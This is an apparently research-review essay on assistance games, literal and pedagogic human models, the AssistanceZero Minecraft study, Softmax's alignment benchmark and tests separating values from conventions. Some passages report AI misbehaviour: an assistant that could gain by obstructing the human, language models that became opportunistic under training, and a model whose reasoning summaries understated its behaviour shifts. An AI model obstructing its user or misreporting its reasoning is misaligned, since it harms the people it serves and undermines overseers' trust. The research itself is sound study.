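An assistance game is a common-payoff game, like Hanabi and Overcooked, except that the reward depends on something only the human can see. A Hanabi agent may be unsure of its cards or its partner's habits, but it always knows what earns a point. The robot in an assistance game doesn't know what earns reward, and its main evidence is the human's behaviour. It will usually score badly if it ignores what she wants, so inferring her values is part of the task.

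Mathematically, however, $\theta$ doesn't have to be a value. The Overcooked kitchen where only one cook sees the recipe has the same structure, with the recipe as $\theta$. Whether an assistance game is about values depends on what its designers use $\theta$ to represent.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also distinguish assistance from imitation. A robot that watched someone make coffee every morning and adopted her reward function as its own would end up trying to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's fixed objective is for her to get what she wants, and learning changes only its estimate of what that is.

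### Giving up a little to teach a lot

Because both players gain when the robot understands the goal, the human has a reason to act in ways that reveal it, even if she gives up some reward by doing so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a game about office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially believes that $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

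Suppose that $\theta$ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 points and one of each item is worth 1, so a person working alone would make two staples. If she does that with the robot watching, it infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9 points. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 points, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. By the same reasoning, she should make one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas with no robot to teach she would do so only at exactly 0.5.

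Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them, but anyone who plays this game well takes the robot's learning into account. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot estimated the reward better from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert demonstrations, even though it still interpreted the teaching demonstrations as expert ones.

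### Two buttons without labels

The best pair of policies is the one a single planner would choose if it could program both players before the human learned $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "clearly infeasible in reality" and leave for later the case where several pairs are equally good.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, give an example of that case. The human wants either a red or a blue object and can press a red or a blue button. If she expects the robot to fetch the red object when she presses blue, she should press blue when she wants red, and the robot should then fetch the red object. This crossed code works as well as matching each button to the object of the same color.

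So conventions matter again as soon as the human has to communicate her goal. The two-button example is Lewis's signalling game with the human's wish as the hidden state. As with the straight and inverted codes for "left", two conventions work equally well, so a robot with exactly the right objective can still bring the wrong object every time if it follows a different convention from the human. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) classes such communication games as a special case of assistance games.

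Fisac and colleagues note that people tend to choose the salient pairing, blue for blue, and expect that robots will need to account for this. But the robot can't derive the pairing from the reward function, because wanting a red object doesn't by itself make the red button the right one to press. Hiding the reward adds a second unknown to the one in Hanabi, so the robot knows neither $\theta$ nor $\pi_H$. What it can learn about the human's wishes depends on its assumptions about how she expresses them.

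### Literal and pedagogic people

Researchers have concentrated on one such assumption, which is whether the human is trying to teach. They distinguish two kinds of human and two kinds of robot:

- A *literal human* acts as she would if nobody were learning from her.
- A *literal robot* assumes that she is literal and updates its beliefs accordingly.
- A *pedagogic human* also considers what a literal robot would conclude from her actions.
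- A *pragmatic robot* assumes that she is pedagogic and interprets her actions as hints.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates the difference with a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement and must work out whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts out undecided and sees someone walk on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the human is literal, assigns probability 2/3 to the grass being forbidden. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the human is pedagogic, is certain that the grass is forbidden, but that certainty is justified only if the person really is teaching.

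Fisac and colleagues worked out a solution in which a pedagogic human and a pragmatic robot each respond correctly to the other. They allow for human error by having the human choose each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the team's expected score after that action and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. In their kitchen experiment, the human wants soup but the robot believes she wants salad. When she waits instead of adding spinach, a literal robot fails to work out the recipe, but a pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach to make that clear, so she must want soup.

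With four possible recipes and $\beta = 5$, the simulated pair made the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% when the human ignored the robot's uncertainty and the robot read her literally. With a perfectly rational human the figures were 100% and 71%, and with a very erratic one ($\beta = 1$) they were 29% and 24%. The pragmatic robot had a correct model of the human in all these simulations.

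### Four blocks and a ceiling

Literal reading can also leave someone with no way to get what she wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a building task small enough to work through by hand.

A person and a robot are building one of two shapes, each made of four blocks, and only the person knows which. So far they have placed one block on top of another. The low shape needs two more blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth. They both gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each wrong one.

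Let $b$ be the probability that the robot gives to the low shape at this stage. A literal human who wants the low shape has to place her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, either position is correct, so she chooses each half the time. When a literal robot sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{low} \mid \text{side}) = \frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b) \times \frac{1}{2}} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

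If $b$ is 0.2, it rises only to 0.33. The robot still considers the tall shape twice as likely, so it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. Starting on top wouldn't have helped her, because the robot would then have been certain that she wanted the tall shape and completed it by putting the last block at the side.

The same thing happens whenever $b$ is below 1/3. Assuming that she is more rational doesn't help, because $2b/(1+b)$ is already what the robot concludes about someone who never makes a mistake. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. The robot has the same goal as she does, and its probabilities may be reasonable, but she can't correct it.

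A pedagogic human gets round the ceiling by thinking about how a literal robot would respond. She imagines one that usually makes the better move but sometimes slips, choosing each move with probability proportional to $e$ raised to its expected score. With $b = 0.2$, the team can expect these points:

| She wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| The low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
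| The tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

If she wants the tall shape, starting with a block on top makes the robot certain of that, whereas starting at the side leaves it assigning a one-third probability to the low shape, which makes it more likely to make a mistake. So she starts on top for the tall shape and at the side for the low one. A pragmatic robot that has followed the same reasoning infers from a block at the side that she wants the low shape, with certainty if she is fully rational, and places the last block beside it. This works however unlikely the robot initially thought the low shape was, as long as it didn't rule it out.

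She loses nothing by signaling, since a block on top is a correct move for the tall shape anyway. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in every game where each goal gets its own signal without loss, one round of this reasoning finds the best possible pair of policies. They also give an algorithm that finds this pair about as quickly as if the robot had known the goal.

This reasoning depends on her imagining that the robot sometimes makes mistakes. If she pictured a literal robot that never made mistakes, she would expect the tall shape whatever she did and would have no reason to prefer either signal. As the imagined robot becomes more reliable, she gains less from signalling and has to act on smaller differences in value. Real people might place the block on top because it seems clearer, but the theory doesn't show that they would.

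Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe the result as an emergent convention, but by Lewis's standard it is hardly an arbitrary one, because only one code earns full marks for both shapes. Under the reverse code, someone who wanted the low shape would have to start with a wrong block. With the two buttons, the two codes really do tie. Even with the blocks, though, the robot still has to know that she is using the code.

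### When the robot misjudges the person

What if she isn't? The block game also shows what a mistaken assumption costs. If 20% of people want the low shape and the robot knows this, the four possible pairs build the right shape this often:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 80% | 60% |
| Pedagogic human | 80% | 100% |

The literal robot always ends up with the tall shape, which is what 80% of people want. The pragmatic robot makes a mistake when a literal human wants the tall shape but happens to start at the side, which accounts for its 40% failure rate.

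Milli and Dragan had already proved that the same order holds in every common-payoff game. Write $H_0$ and $H_1$ for the literal and pedagogic human, $R_0$ and $R_1$ for the literal and pragmatic robot, and $U$ for the score they share. Then

$$U(H_0, R_1) \le U(H_0, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_1).$$

The inequalities follow from the definitions. $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$, so replacing it with $R_1$ can't help. $H_1$ is defined as an improvement on $H_0$, so she does at least as well with $R_0$ as $H_0$ does. $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$, so replacing it with $R_0$ can't help either. Reading a teacher literally is therefore never worse than reading lessons into the behaviour of someone who isn't teaching.

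They then tested the assumption on routes that 60 people had taken through a grid in an earlier experiment. The goal was worth 10 points, and each of three tile colours could be safe or take away 2 points, which makes eight possible reward functions. One group earned money only for their own points. The other group heard that a learner would study their route, and also earned the learner's points. These teachers tended to visit more of the safe colours and sometimes walked over them repeatedly.

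As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Less expectedly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with the teachers, although this difference wasn't significant. The pragmatic robot used a respected model from cognitive science, with settings chosen to match these same people.

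Part of the trouble was that only 70% of the teachers behaved more like the pedagogic model than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot would still have been ahead, so the teachers must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified.

Milli and Dragan prove that a model that better predicts people's behaviour can make a robot worse at inferring their goals. In their example, people want either A or B and act in one of three ways. Action 1 occurs only with wish A and action 3 only with wish B, so both actions reveal the wish under either of the models they compare. Action 2 is ambiguous, and in nine observations it occurs once with wish A and twice with wish B. The first model gives four times as much probability as the second to everything people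 did, because it is right about how often they take action 3. But it treats action 2 as equally likely under both wishes, so it gives less probability to what they wanted (0.125 against 0.148).

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the human does, whether or not its model is accurate, and this gives her more control over the outcome. The block game partly supports this. With the literal robot, nobody ever gets the low shape, and nothing they do can change that. With the pragmatic robot, everybody who wants the low shape gets it, even people who have never thought about teaching. The pragmatic robot's errors affect people who want the tall shape and start at the side, and they could avoid these errors by learning the code.

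This is a good argument for considering control as well as average success, but it doesn't weaken the theorem. With the numbers above, the pragmatic robot does better on average only if more than half of the people are teaching. Control is also less useful to someone who doesn't know how to use it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked their results by computation, without human participants, so we don't know how many people would find the code unprompted.

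### Building houses in Minecraft

Earlier assistance games had at most about twenty possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than $10^{400}$. A human and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Each position contains one of ten types of block, including air. Only the human can see the plan for the house. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed, and lose a point for each block wrongly placed or removed.

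They first tried PPO, a standard trial-and-error learning method, but the assistant mostly learned to do nothing. Early in training, almost any block it places is wrong, and the shared score also changes with the human's actions, so the assistant gets very little usable information about its own actions.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, as follows:

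1. A neural network looks at everything that has happened so far and estimates, for each position in the grid, how likely each type of block is to be part of the plan.
2. The same network predicts what the human will do next.
3. A search tries out possible sequences of moves. It uses the predicted human in place of the real one, and it scores each move by its average reward over the plans that the network considers possible.
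4. During training, the true plan and the human's actual moves serve to correct the predictions, and the network also learns to choose the moves that the search preferred.

The next table gives average results with a simulated human, over 1,000 houses that the assistants hadn't seen in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's block actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
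| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Turning off the search after training didn't change these results, so the assistant's advantage didn't come from extra computation during the game.

The simulated human matters as much as the assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human builders. Some only pursued the reward, others imitated 18 recorded games by five people, and a third group used piKL, the mix of imitation and search used in the Hanabi agent piKL3. In the table, a lower prediction error means the model better predicts what people do when they build alone.

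| Model of the human | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward only (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

Models that only pursued the reward built far too efficiently, and assistants trained with them did worst when paired with other models. The piKL models generally produced the best assistants. An assistant therefore needs to know how people build as well as what they might be building. For example, if someone outlines a foundation, the trained assistant digs it out for them.

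In the human study, 16 participants each built the same house five times, once for practice and then once in each of four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate expert help. They didn't know which assistant they had, and Laidlaw and colleagues balanced the order of the conditions so that practice wouldn't favour any of them. Participants rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

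| Assistant | Mean helpfulness | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 4.0 | ± 0.5 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | ± 0.4 |
| Trained by imitation | 1.7 | ± 0.3 |

With AssistanceZero, people needed significantly fewer block actions than when they built alone ($p < 0.05$ in a one-sided test). In simulation with the piKL human, AssistanceZero reduced the number from 245 to 179, while the imitation-trained assistant reduced it only to 241. But the imitation-trained assistant is a weak baseline. It first learned from 10,000 simulated building games, but its only examples of expert help came from nine recorded games. Laidlaw and colleagues present it as a counterpart to the way companies train chatbots, but the comparison is weak evidence about chatbots themselves.

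Some of the assistant's help required very little inference about what this particular person wanted. Almost every house has a foundation, so an assistant that knows what houses generally look like can guess a good deal. Its response to corrections is better evidence that it inferred the person's goal. When it had built the walls too high and the human removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks as well, which participants said impressed them. A general idea of houses wouldn't tell the assistant how high these walls should be, so it must have learned that from the person's action.

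The assistant also had to interpret the action correctly. Someone might remove a single block to make a window, but given how people correct each other, it is sensible to read the removal as a correction to the whole row. The assistant could learn that reading from records of human play. In this game, it uses its knowledge of people's habits to find out what they want.

### How fast can two strangers learn?

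The Minecraft assistant was trained with a fixed model of the human. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ask how quickly a human and an assistant can learn to work together when neither has a model of the other. In each round, the human has a goal, $\theta_t$, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both then see the reward. The goals can change in any way that doesn't depend on the players' actions.

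They measure performance by comparing the total reward with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same sequence:

$$\text{regret} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{e}\right) \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{t}, \pi_A^{t}; \theta_t).$$

The factor $1 - 1/e$, about 0.63, means that the players aim for only 63% of the best possible total. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no practical algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The problem is hard because the human may have fewer actions than wishes. The pair must then choose a small set of responses that satisfies as many of her wishes as possible, which computer scientists already know is very hard to do well.

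If the players agree on nothing in advance, regret grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. If they share a code that translates sequences of human actions into instructions for the assistant, it grows roughly as $T^{1/2}$, the best possible rate. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall per round falls as $T^{-1/4}$ without the code and as $T^{-1/2}$ with it. Halving the shortfall therefore takes 16 times as many rounds without the code and 4 times as many with it.

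The code is a convention in almost exactly Lewis's sense, since many different codes would work as long as both players shared the same one. The human can use it to tell the assistant to change its policy and then spell out the new one, so the assistant doesn't have to discover it by experiment. Nobody knows yet whether players without a code could learn at the faster rate.

Even the slower rate is guaranteed only if the assistant sees the reward after every round. A household robot would rarely get such a clear report of how satisfied its owner was. The guarantees also require the human to follow a particular learning algorithm, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues didn't test whether people learn in a similar way.

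### What the game takes for granted

The Minecraft experiment is much better evidence of value inference than a high score in Hanabi or Overcooked, because the assistant didn't know the goal and had to find out something about it to help as it did. But the goal was the layout of a few hundred blocks. The experimenters drew each participant's house at random from a collection and displayed the plan on the screen, and participants wanted to build it because that was the task. A participant who wanted a larger window had no way to put that into $\theta$, and the window would have counted as a mistake under the official reward. The helpfulness ratings could have reflected that preference, but the assistant had never trained on ratings.

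An assistance game also assumes that the designers have included the person's real wish among the possible values of $\theta$. If the robot initially gives a wish zero probability, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero, however clearly the person expresses it. This hardly restricts the choice of house when there are $10^{400}$ possible layouts, but it is a more serious restriction when people want things that nobody thought to list.

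The most important assumption is that the human and the robot share a reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that misalignment in AI comes entirely from missing information, because anyone who could write down the right reward function could program it into the machine. This is true by definition in their game, where the robot gains whatever the human gains and so has every reason to help once it knows how. The game can test whether an agent with that objective is able to discover and carry out the human's wishes, but not whether an agent with different aims would adopt the human's.

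To give PPO clearer feedback, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for blocks that it placed or removed itself. This assistant still has to work out the plan, since it loses points for wrong blocks, and it would usually build the same walls as an assistant that shares the human's goal. But it would gain by keeping the human away from a block so that it could place the block itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous and point out that it no longer solves the assistance game. The difference would show only when the assistant could earn more by getting in the human's way, so while there is plenty of work for both players, an observer who saw only the finished houses might not notice it.

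## What a test must vary to tell values from conventions

Softmax, the research lab behind the online Hanabi league, also built a suite of team games to measure alignment. According to Softmax's *the alignment league benchmark*, the games test how well an AI agent can align with other AIs and humans. The benchmark scores the team as a whole, so a high score may reflect convention-following rather than value alignment, as it may in Hanabi or Overcooked.

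### Random teams, one score and no words

In the first game, Cogs vs Clips, a team of agents called Cogs gathers resources, runs machines and assembles "hearts" on an asteroid, while a swarm of automated opponents, the Clips, takes over the team's facilities. No Cog can succeed alone. Each sees only part of the map, and they can communicate only by moving and showing emotes such as a heart. Under the original rules in Softmax's *CoGames*, agents earned a reward only for completed hearts. A later version rewards the team continuously for the territory it holds.

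Entrants upload a policy, and Softmax places it in random teams with policies from other entrants. The main measure is called Value Over Replacement Policy:

$$\text{VORP} = \text{average team score with the entrant} - \text{average team score without it}.$$

If teams of existing entrants average 40 hearts and teams that include the newcomer average 46, the newcomer's value is 6. A negative value means teams do worse with it. This measure is sensible because an agent that hinders its team-mates will score badly, however skilful it is alone. The random teams also stop designers from relying on private codes that only copies of one agent understand.

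Softmax calls this alignment because of its theory about groups. *Align to flourish* describes "organic alignment", in which individuals who depend on each other come to share the goal of the group's flourishing, as liver cells and muscle cells do in a body. It contrasts this with systems of control, which work only until the rules or the people in charge are wrong. Emmett Shear, who runs Softmax, told Patrick McKenzie in *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear* that alignment is always *to* something. He rejects even the aim of building an AI that does what its user wants, and would prefer one that understands itself as part of humanity and wants to remain so. If alignment is constant mutual adjustment, a game with unfamiliar team-mates and very few signals exercises the right skill.

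But Softmax also holds that alignment is a matter of shared fundamental goals, and the benchmark gives every team a shared goal before play begins, so the agents only have to work out who should do what. Softmax lists "inference of teammates' goals" among the required skills, but explains it as predicting others' actions from limited signals, which is close to what "intention" meant for the cooking agent PIP. An agent that only wanted hearts could play identically to one that cared about its teammates and earn the same value.

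Being a good team-mate to other AIs doesn't guarantee that an AI will treat people outside the team well. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. A commenter on *alignment first intelligence later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worried that organically aligned AIs might come to see humans as parasites on the larger whole. That is speculation, but a benchmark in which only the Cogs' score counts couldn't detect such an attitude.

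Softmax acknowledged much of this in its plan, in which later games would have agents develop shared goals, then align around shared values, and eventually play with people. The original software didn't last that long. Softmax had retired it by the end of May 2026, according to PyPI's *cogames* (2026), its page in the main catalogue of Python packages. Softmax now runs a wider set of leagues to which people bring their coding agents, and Softmax's *Division standings* includes a repackaged Cogs vs Clips. A game about values would need partners who want different things, but another of the new games, Softmax's *Babel*, is openly about conventions. Over 24 rounds, four agents must give meaning to 16 arbitrary symbols so they can describe shapes, colours and numbers to each other.

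### What the earlier tests varied

| Test | Do both players know the reward? | Can partners want different things? | Do conventions change? | Are people involved? | Can helping cost the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis's signalling game | Yes | No | Yes, between pairs | Sometimes | No |
| Signalling with a biased sender | Yes | Yes | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Hanabi cross-play | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
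| Hanabi and Overcooked with people | Only the official one | Not by design | Only as people differ | Yes | Not by design |
| Overcooked with hidden preferences | Only the official one | Yes | Not separately | Yes | Not by design |
| Minecraft assistance game | No, only the human | Yes | Not by design | Yes | No |
| Alignment League Benchmark | Yes | No | Yes, between teams | Planned as players | No |

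None of these tests varies wishes and conventions independently. In the tomato-soup experiment, a partner's taste and habits varied together. In the Minecraft study, the house plans changed, but nobody asked the builders to change how they signalled a mistake.

The last column is nearly empty because in most of these games, the outcome that rewards the agent also helps its partner. The exception is signalling with a biased sender, where the question is how much the sender can credibly tell the receiver, and both players know her bias from the start.

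### A kitchen with two wishes and two codes

A test set in a small hypothetical kitchen could vary both values and conventions. A person wants either onion soup or tomato soup, and only she knows which. She puts an onion or a tomato on the counter, and the agent makes one of the two soups. Some people use the code "make this", while others use "make the other", perhaps because they put out what they want the agent to clear away. The agent scores 1 if it makes the soup she wants and 0 if it makes the other.

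Three agents take the test. The first always makes onion soup, the second always assumes the code is "make this", and the third works out which code she uses and uses it to infer what she wants.

| She wants | Her code | She puts out | Always onion | Always "make this" | Infers the wish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onion | Make this | Onion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tomato | Make this | Tomato | 0 | 1 | 1 |
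| Onion | Make the other | Tomato | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tomato | Make the other | Onion | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three agents are perfect in the first row, so testing only that row would rank them equal. Varying only the wish (the first two rows) exposes the agent that always makes onion soup, but the other two still tie. Varying only the code (the first and third rows) exposes the agent that assumes "make this", but then the onion agent, which ignores everyone, ties with the agent that infers the wish.

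The average over all four rows isn't enough either. The first two agents both average 50%, as would an agent that tossed a coin, so the experimenter has to look at each row separately. Three rows would be enough to separate these three agents, but the fourth is needed to detect an agent that follows "make this" when it recognises that code and defaults to onion soup when it doesn't. That agent fails only with someone who wants tomato soup and uses the other code.

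If both codes are equally likely, the ingredient alone gives the third agent no information about her wish, as with the straight and inverted codes for "left". The agent needs separate evidence about which code she is using.

The evidence must not give away her current wish. For example, the agent could first watch her with another helper. If she puts out an onion, sends back the onion soup and happily eats the tomato soup, her code is "make the other". The experimenter then draws her next wish at random. Alternatively, the agent could learn from her reaction to its own first soup. It would get the first soup right half the time and the other nine right every time, for an average of 9.5 out of 10.

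Five games per row are enough to rule out luck, since an agent that guesses has less than one chance in a million of getting all 20 right. A more serious worry is that an agent trained on all four rows might have memorised what to do in each. The final test should therefore include a code that the agent never saw in training, such as putting the ingredient on the left of the counter to mean "make this" and on the right to mean "make the other".

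### Putting a price on helping

The third agent knows what she wants, but it also scores a point for making it. To find out whether it would serve her wish anyway, the experimenter can give the agent a payoff of its own. Suppose it earns 10 points for making onion soup and $10 - k$ for tomato soup, whatever she wants, while she gains 5 points if she gets her soup. An agent that gives her points a weight of $\lambda$ relative to its own will make the tomato soup she wants if

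$$5\lambda > k.$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$, the agent will give up as many as 2 points to please her. With $\lambda = 0$, it makes onion soup as soon as pleasing her would mean losing any points. The experimenter can estimate $\lambda$ by raising $k$ until the agent switches. Onion should be the lower-scoring soup in half of the games, so that a preference for onion soup isn't mistaken for indifference to her.

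An agent that makes the cheap onion soup when its partner wants tomato may not care what she wants, or may not have understood it. Asking the agent to predict her choice, with a separate reward for a correct prediction, would distinguish the two explanations. If it predicts tomato but still makes onion, it has inferred her values but not acted on them.

One round of the kitchen test may not show how an agent will behave later. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train language models in social dilemmas, where each player can gain at the group's expense. The models started out fairly cooperative and became opportunistic. An agent that passed the test would need to take it again after any training of that kind.

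### Wrong wishes and wrong moves

Two agents in a cooking game can make the same wrong soup for different reasons, and *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, by Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, offers a way to measure the difference. In a delegation game, people hand tasks to machines, which then deal with one another on their behalf. A self-driving car has an alignment problem if it takes the motorway because its objective differs from that of its passenger, who would prefer the beachfront. It has a capability problem if it shares the passenger's objective but miscalculates the route.

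To measure alignment, they list the person's payoff for every outcome, $\hat{u}$, and the agent's, $u$. Adding the same number to every payoff, or doubling them all, doesn't change what anyone prefers. They therefore shift and rescale each list to a standard form, written $\hat{u}_\nu$ and $u_\nu$, and take the distance between the two:

$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \hat{u}_\nu - u_\nu \rVert.$$

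The result is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. Suppose the person in the kitchen values tomato soup at 1, onion soup at 0 and no soup at −1, while the agent values onion at 1, tomato at 0 and no soup at −1. Using straight-line distance, their alignment is 0.5, because they disagree about which soup is best but agree that having none is worst.

Capability is how close an agent comes to the best result it could have got, judged by its own preferences and given what the others do. An agent that wants her to have the soup she wants, but reads every code as "make this", has perfect alignment and poor capability in half of the games. An agent that prefers onion soup and reads every code correctly has an alignment of 0.5 and full capability. When she wants tomato soup and puts out an onion, both agents make onion soup.

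Sourbut and colleagues prove that their measures of alignment and capability are independent, so an agent can combine any level of one with any level of the other. They also define versions for whole groups. A group is perfectly aligned exactly when its members have identical preferences, as agents do when they all pursue a shared score. By this standard, entrants in the Alignment League Benchmark that pursue the shared score can differ only in capability.

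In simulations with 100 randomly generated games, Sourbut and colleagues found alignment much easier to estimate than capability. However, the observer in those simulations saw both the people's payoffs and the agents' payoffs for every sampled outcome. An experimenter can't observe an AI system's payoffs directly and has to infer them from what the system does.

### Learning about a partner without caring

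If an agent learned enough about its partner, would it start to help? Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, separated the two in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5. Each agent gives a weight of $\lambda$ to its partner's payoff and $1 - \lambda$ to its own. (This is a slightly different scale from the kitchen's, where the agent's own points always had a weight of 1.)

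Suppose that the agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability $p$. Looking one round ahead, it values cooperating above defecting by

$$5\lambda - 1 - p.$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is negative for every $p$, so a better estimate of $p$ can't change a selfish agent's choice. The simulations gave the same result. The figures below are averages over 25 runs of 100 rounds.

| Both agents in the pair | Rounds in which both cooperate |
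|---|---|
| Selfish, with a fixed method of predicting the partner | 0% |
| Selfish, and learning about the partner | 0% |
| Caring ($\lambda = 0.6$), and learning about the partner | 95% |

Learning did help agents close to the threshold. With $\lambda = 0.4$ and a more caring partner, it raised mutual cooperation from 46.9% to 52.8%, the largest gain Albarracin and colleagues observed.

The zeros in the table follow almost directly from the payoffs, so they are more an illustration than a discovery about social behaviour. They also depend on the agents planning only one round ahead. When an agent with $\lambda = 0.3$ faced a partner that always copied its last move, planning two rounds ahead instead of one raised its cooperation rate from 47% to 95%. The agent's concern for its partner was unchanged, but its longer planning took into account that the partner would return its cooperation.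 An observer who saw only the cooperation might easily have attributed the increase to greater concern for the partner.

A caring agent paired with a selfish one kept cooperating and earned about 5 points less per round. A test that simply rewarded the highest $\lambda$ would therefore favour agents that care without limit, which anyone can exploit.

The prisoner's dilemma is also a poor test for spite. Agents that valued their partner's losses defected in every round, and indifferent agents defected 99.9% of the time. An experimenter needs different payoffs to tell the two apart.

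### Reading motives from many small choices

Research on people shows that the choice of payoffs affects whether a game can distinguish between motives. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, used a simple game in which one person chooses between two ways of paying herself and a passive stranger. In the usual version, both options add up to the same total. If she turns down 5 for herself and 1 for the stranger in favour of 3 each, she may be generous or she may dislike unequal outcomes, and the fixed total makes it impossible to tell which.

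A second choice can separate them. Offered 3 each, or 3 for herself and 5 for the stranger, a generous person takes the second option and a person who only dislikes inequality takes the first. Stanley and colleagues drew all four payoffs at random from 1 to 5, which gives 625 possible games, and fitted equations to the choices. A simplified version of one of them is

$$U = V_1 x + V_2 y - \alpha \max(y - x, 0) - \beta \max(x - y, 0),$$

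where $x$ is the chooser's payoff and $y$ the stranger's. $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the weights on each person's payoff, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure the dislike of being behind and of being ahead. Leaving out a term can mislead. Without $V_2$, for example, real concern for the stranger would show up as a dislike of inequality.

Participants also took turns predicting what others would choose. This distinguished their beliefs about other people from their own preferences, as the separate prediction would in the kitchen.

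Most people cared about the stranger to some extent, but they weighted their own payoff about nine times as heavily, which is a $\lambda$ of roughly 0.1 on the scale Albarracin and colleagues used. Their simulated pairs with that $\lambda$ cooperated in fewer than 1% of rounds. The comparison is rough, because Stanley and colleagues also allowed for inequality and for payoffs whose value isn't proportional to their size. Still, it suggests that much everyday cooperation depends on something besides concern for the other person's payoff, such as reputation or the expectation of something in return.

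*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) points out that an agent may give something up for a partner because it cares about the partner or because it expects to benefit later. Such a sacrifice can therefore be misleading evidence of the agent's values. Perrault and Wilder tested three language models in a simulated world where each model earns credits to pay its own running costs and shuts down if it runs out. The models chose between packages of work and pay for themselves and another AI. In some conditions the other AI wouldn't learn of the decision, and in others future partners would see a record of it.

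GPT-5.6 Sol valued another model's credits as highly as its own only if that model was its continuation, a "fork" of itself or a model with similar goals. It became more generous when its decisions were public, which suggests that reputation affected its choices. GLM 5.3 behaved broadly the same way. Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every other model's credits as highly as its own, and making its decisions public made little difference. But it was more willing to let another model shut down if that model tended to spend its spare credits on video games.

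The last result matters for any test of service, because an agent may help generously with wishes it approves of and much less with wishes it considers a waste. In the kitchen, some partners should therefore want something harmless but pointless, such as soup in a particular bowl. Asking the agent for its reasons is a weaker check, because GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning summaries understated or left out several shifts in its behaviour.

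All the partners in this study were AIs, and Perrault and Wilder warn that current models behave quite differently depending on how a task is framed. It is also unclear whether losing fictional credits is a real cost to a language model. They suggest rewarding a model with the kinds of work it tends to choose, or training it to value an invented currency. Until researchers establish which incentives work, a measured $\lambda$ describes how a model acts in one scenario and may not carry over to another.

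### Conventions that people care about

One could object that the kitchen test separates values from conventions incorrectly, because respecting people's conventions is part of being aligned with them. A helper who knows what everyone in a household wants but ignores the way they do things would be hard to live with. Lewis's definition of convention supports the objection. Under its fourth clause, people who follow a convention want everyone else to follow it too, so an agent that follows it satisfies at least one of their wishes.

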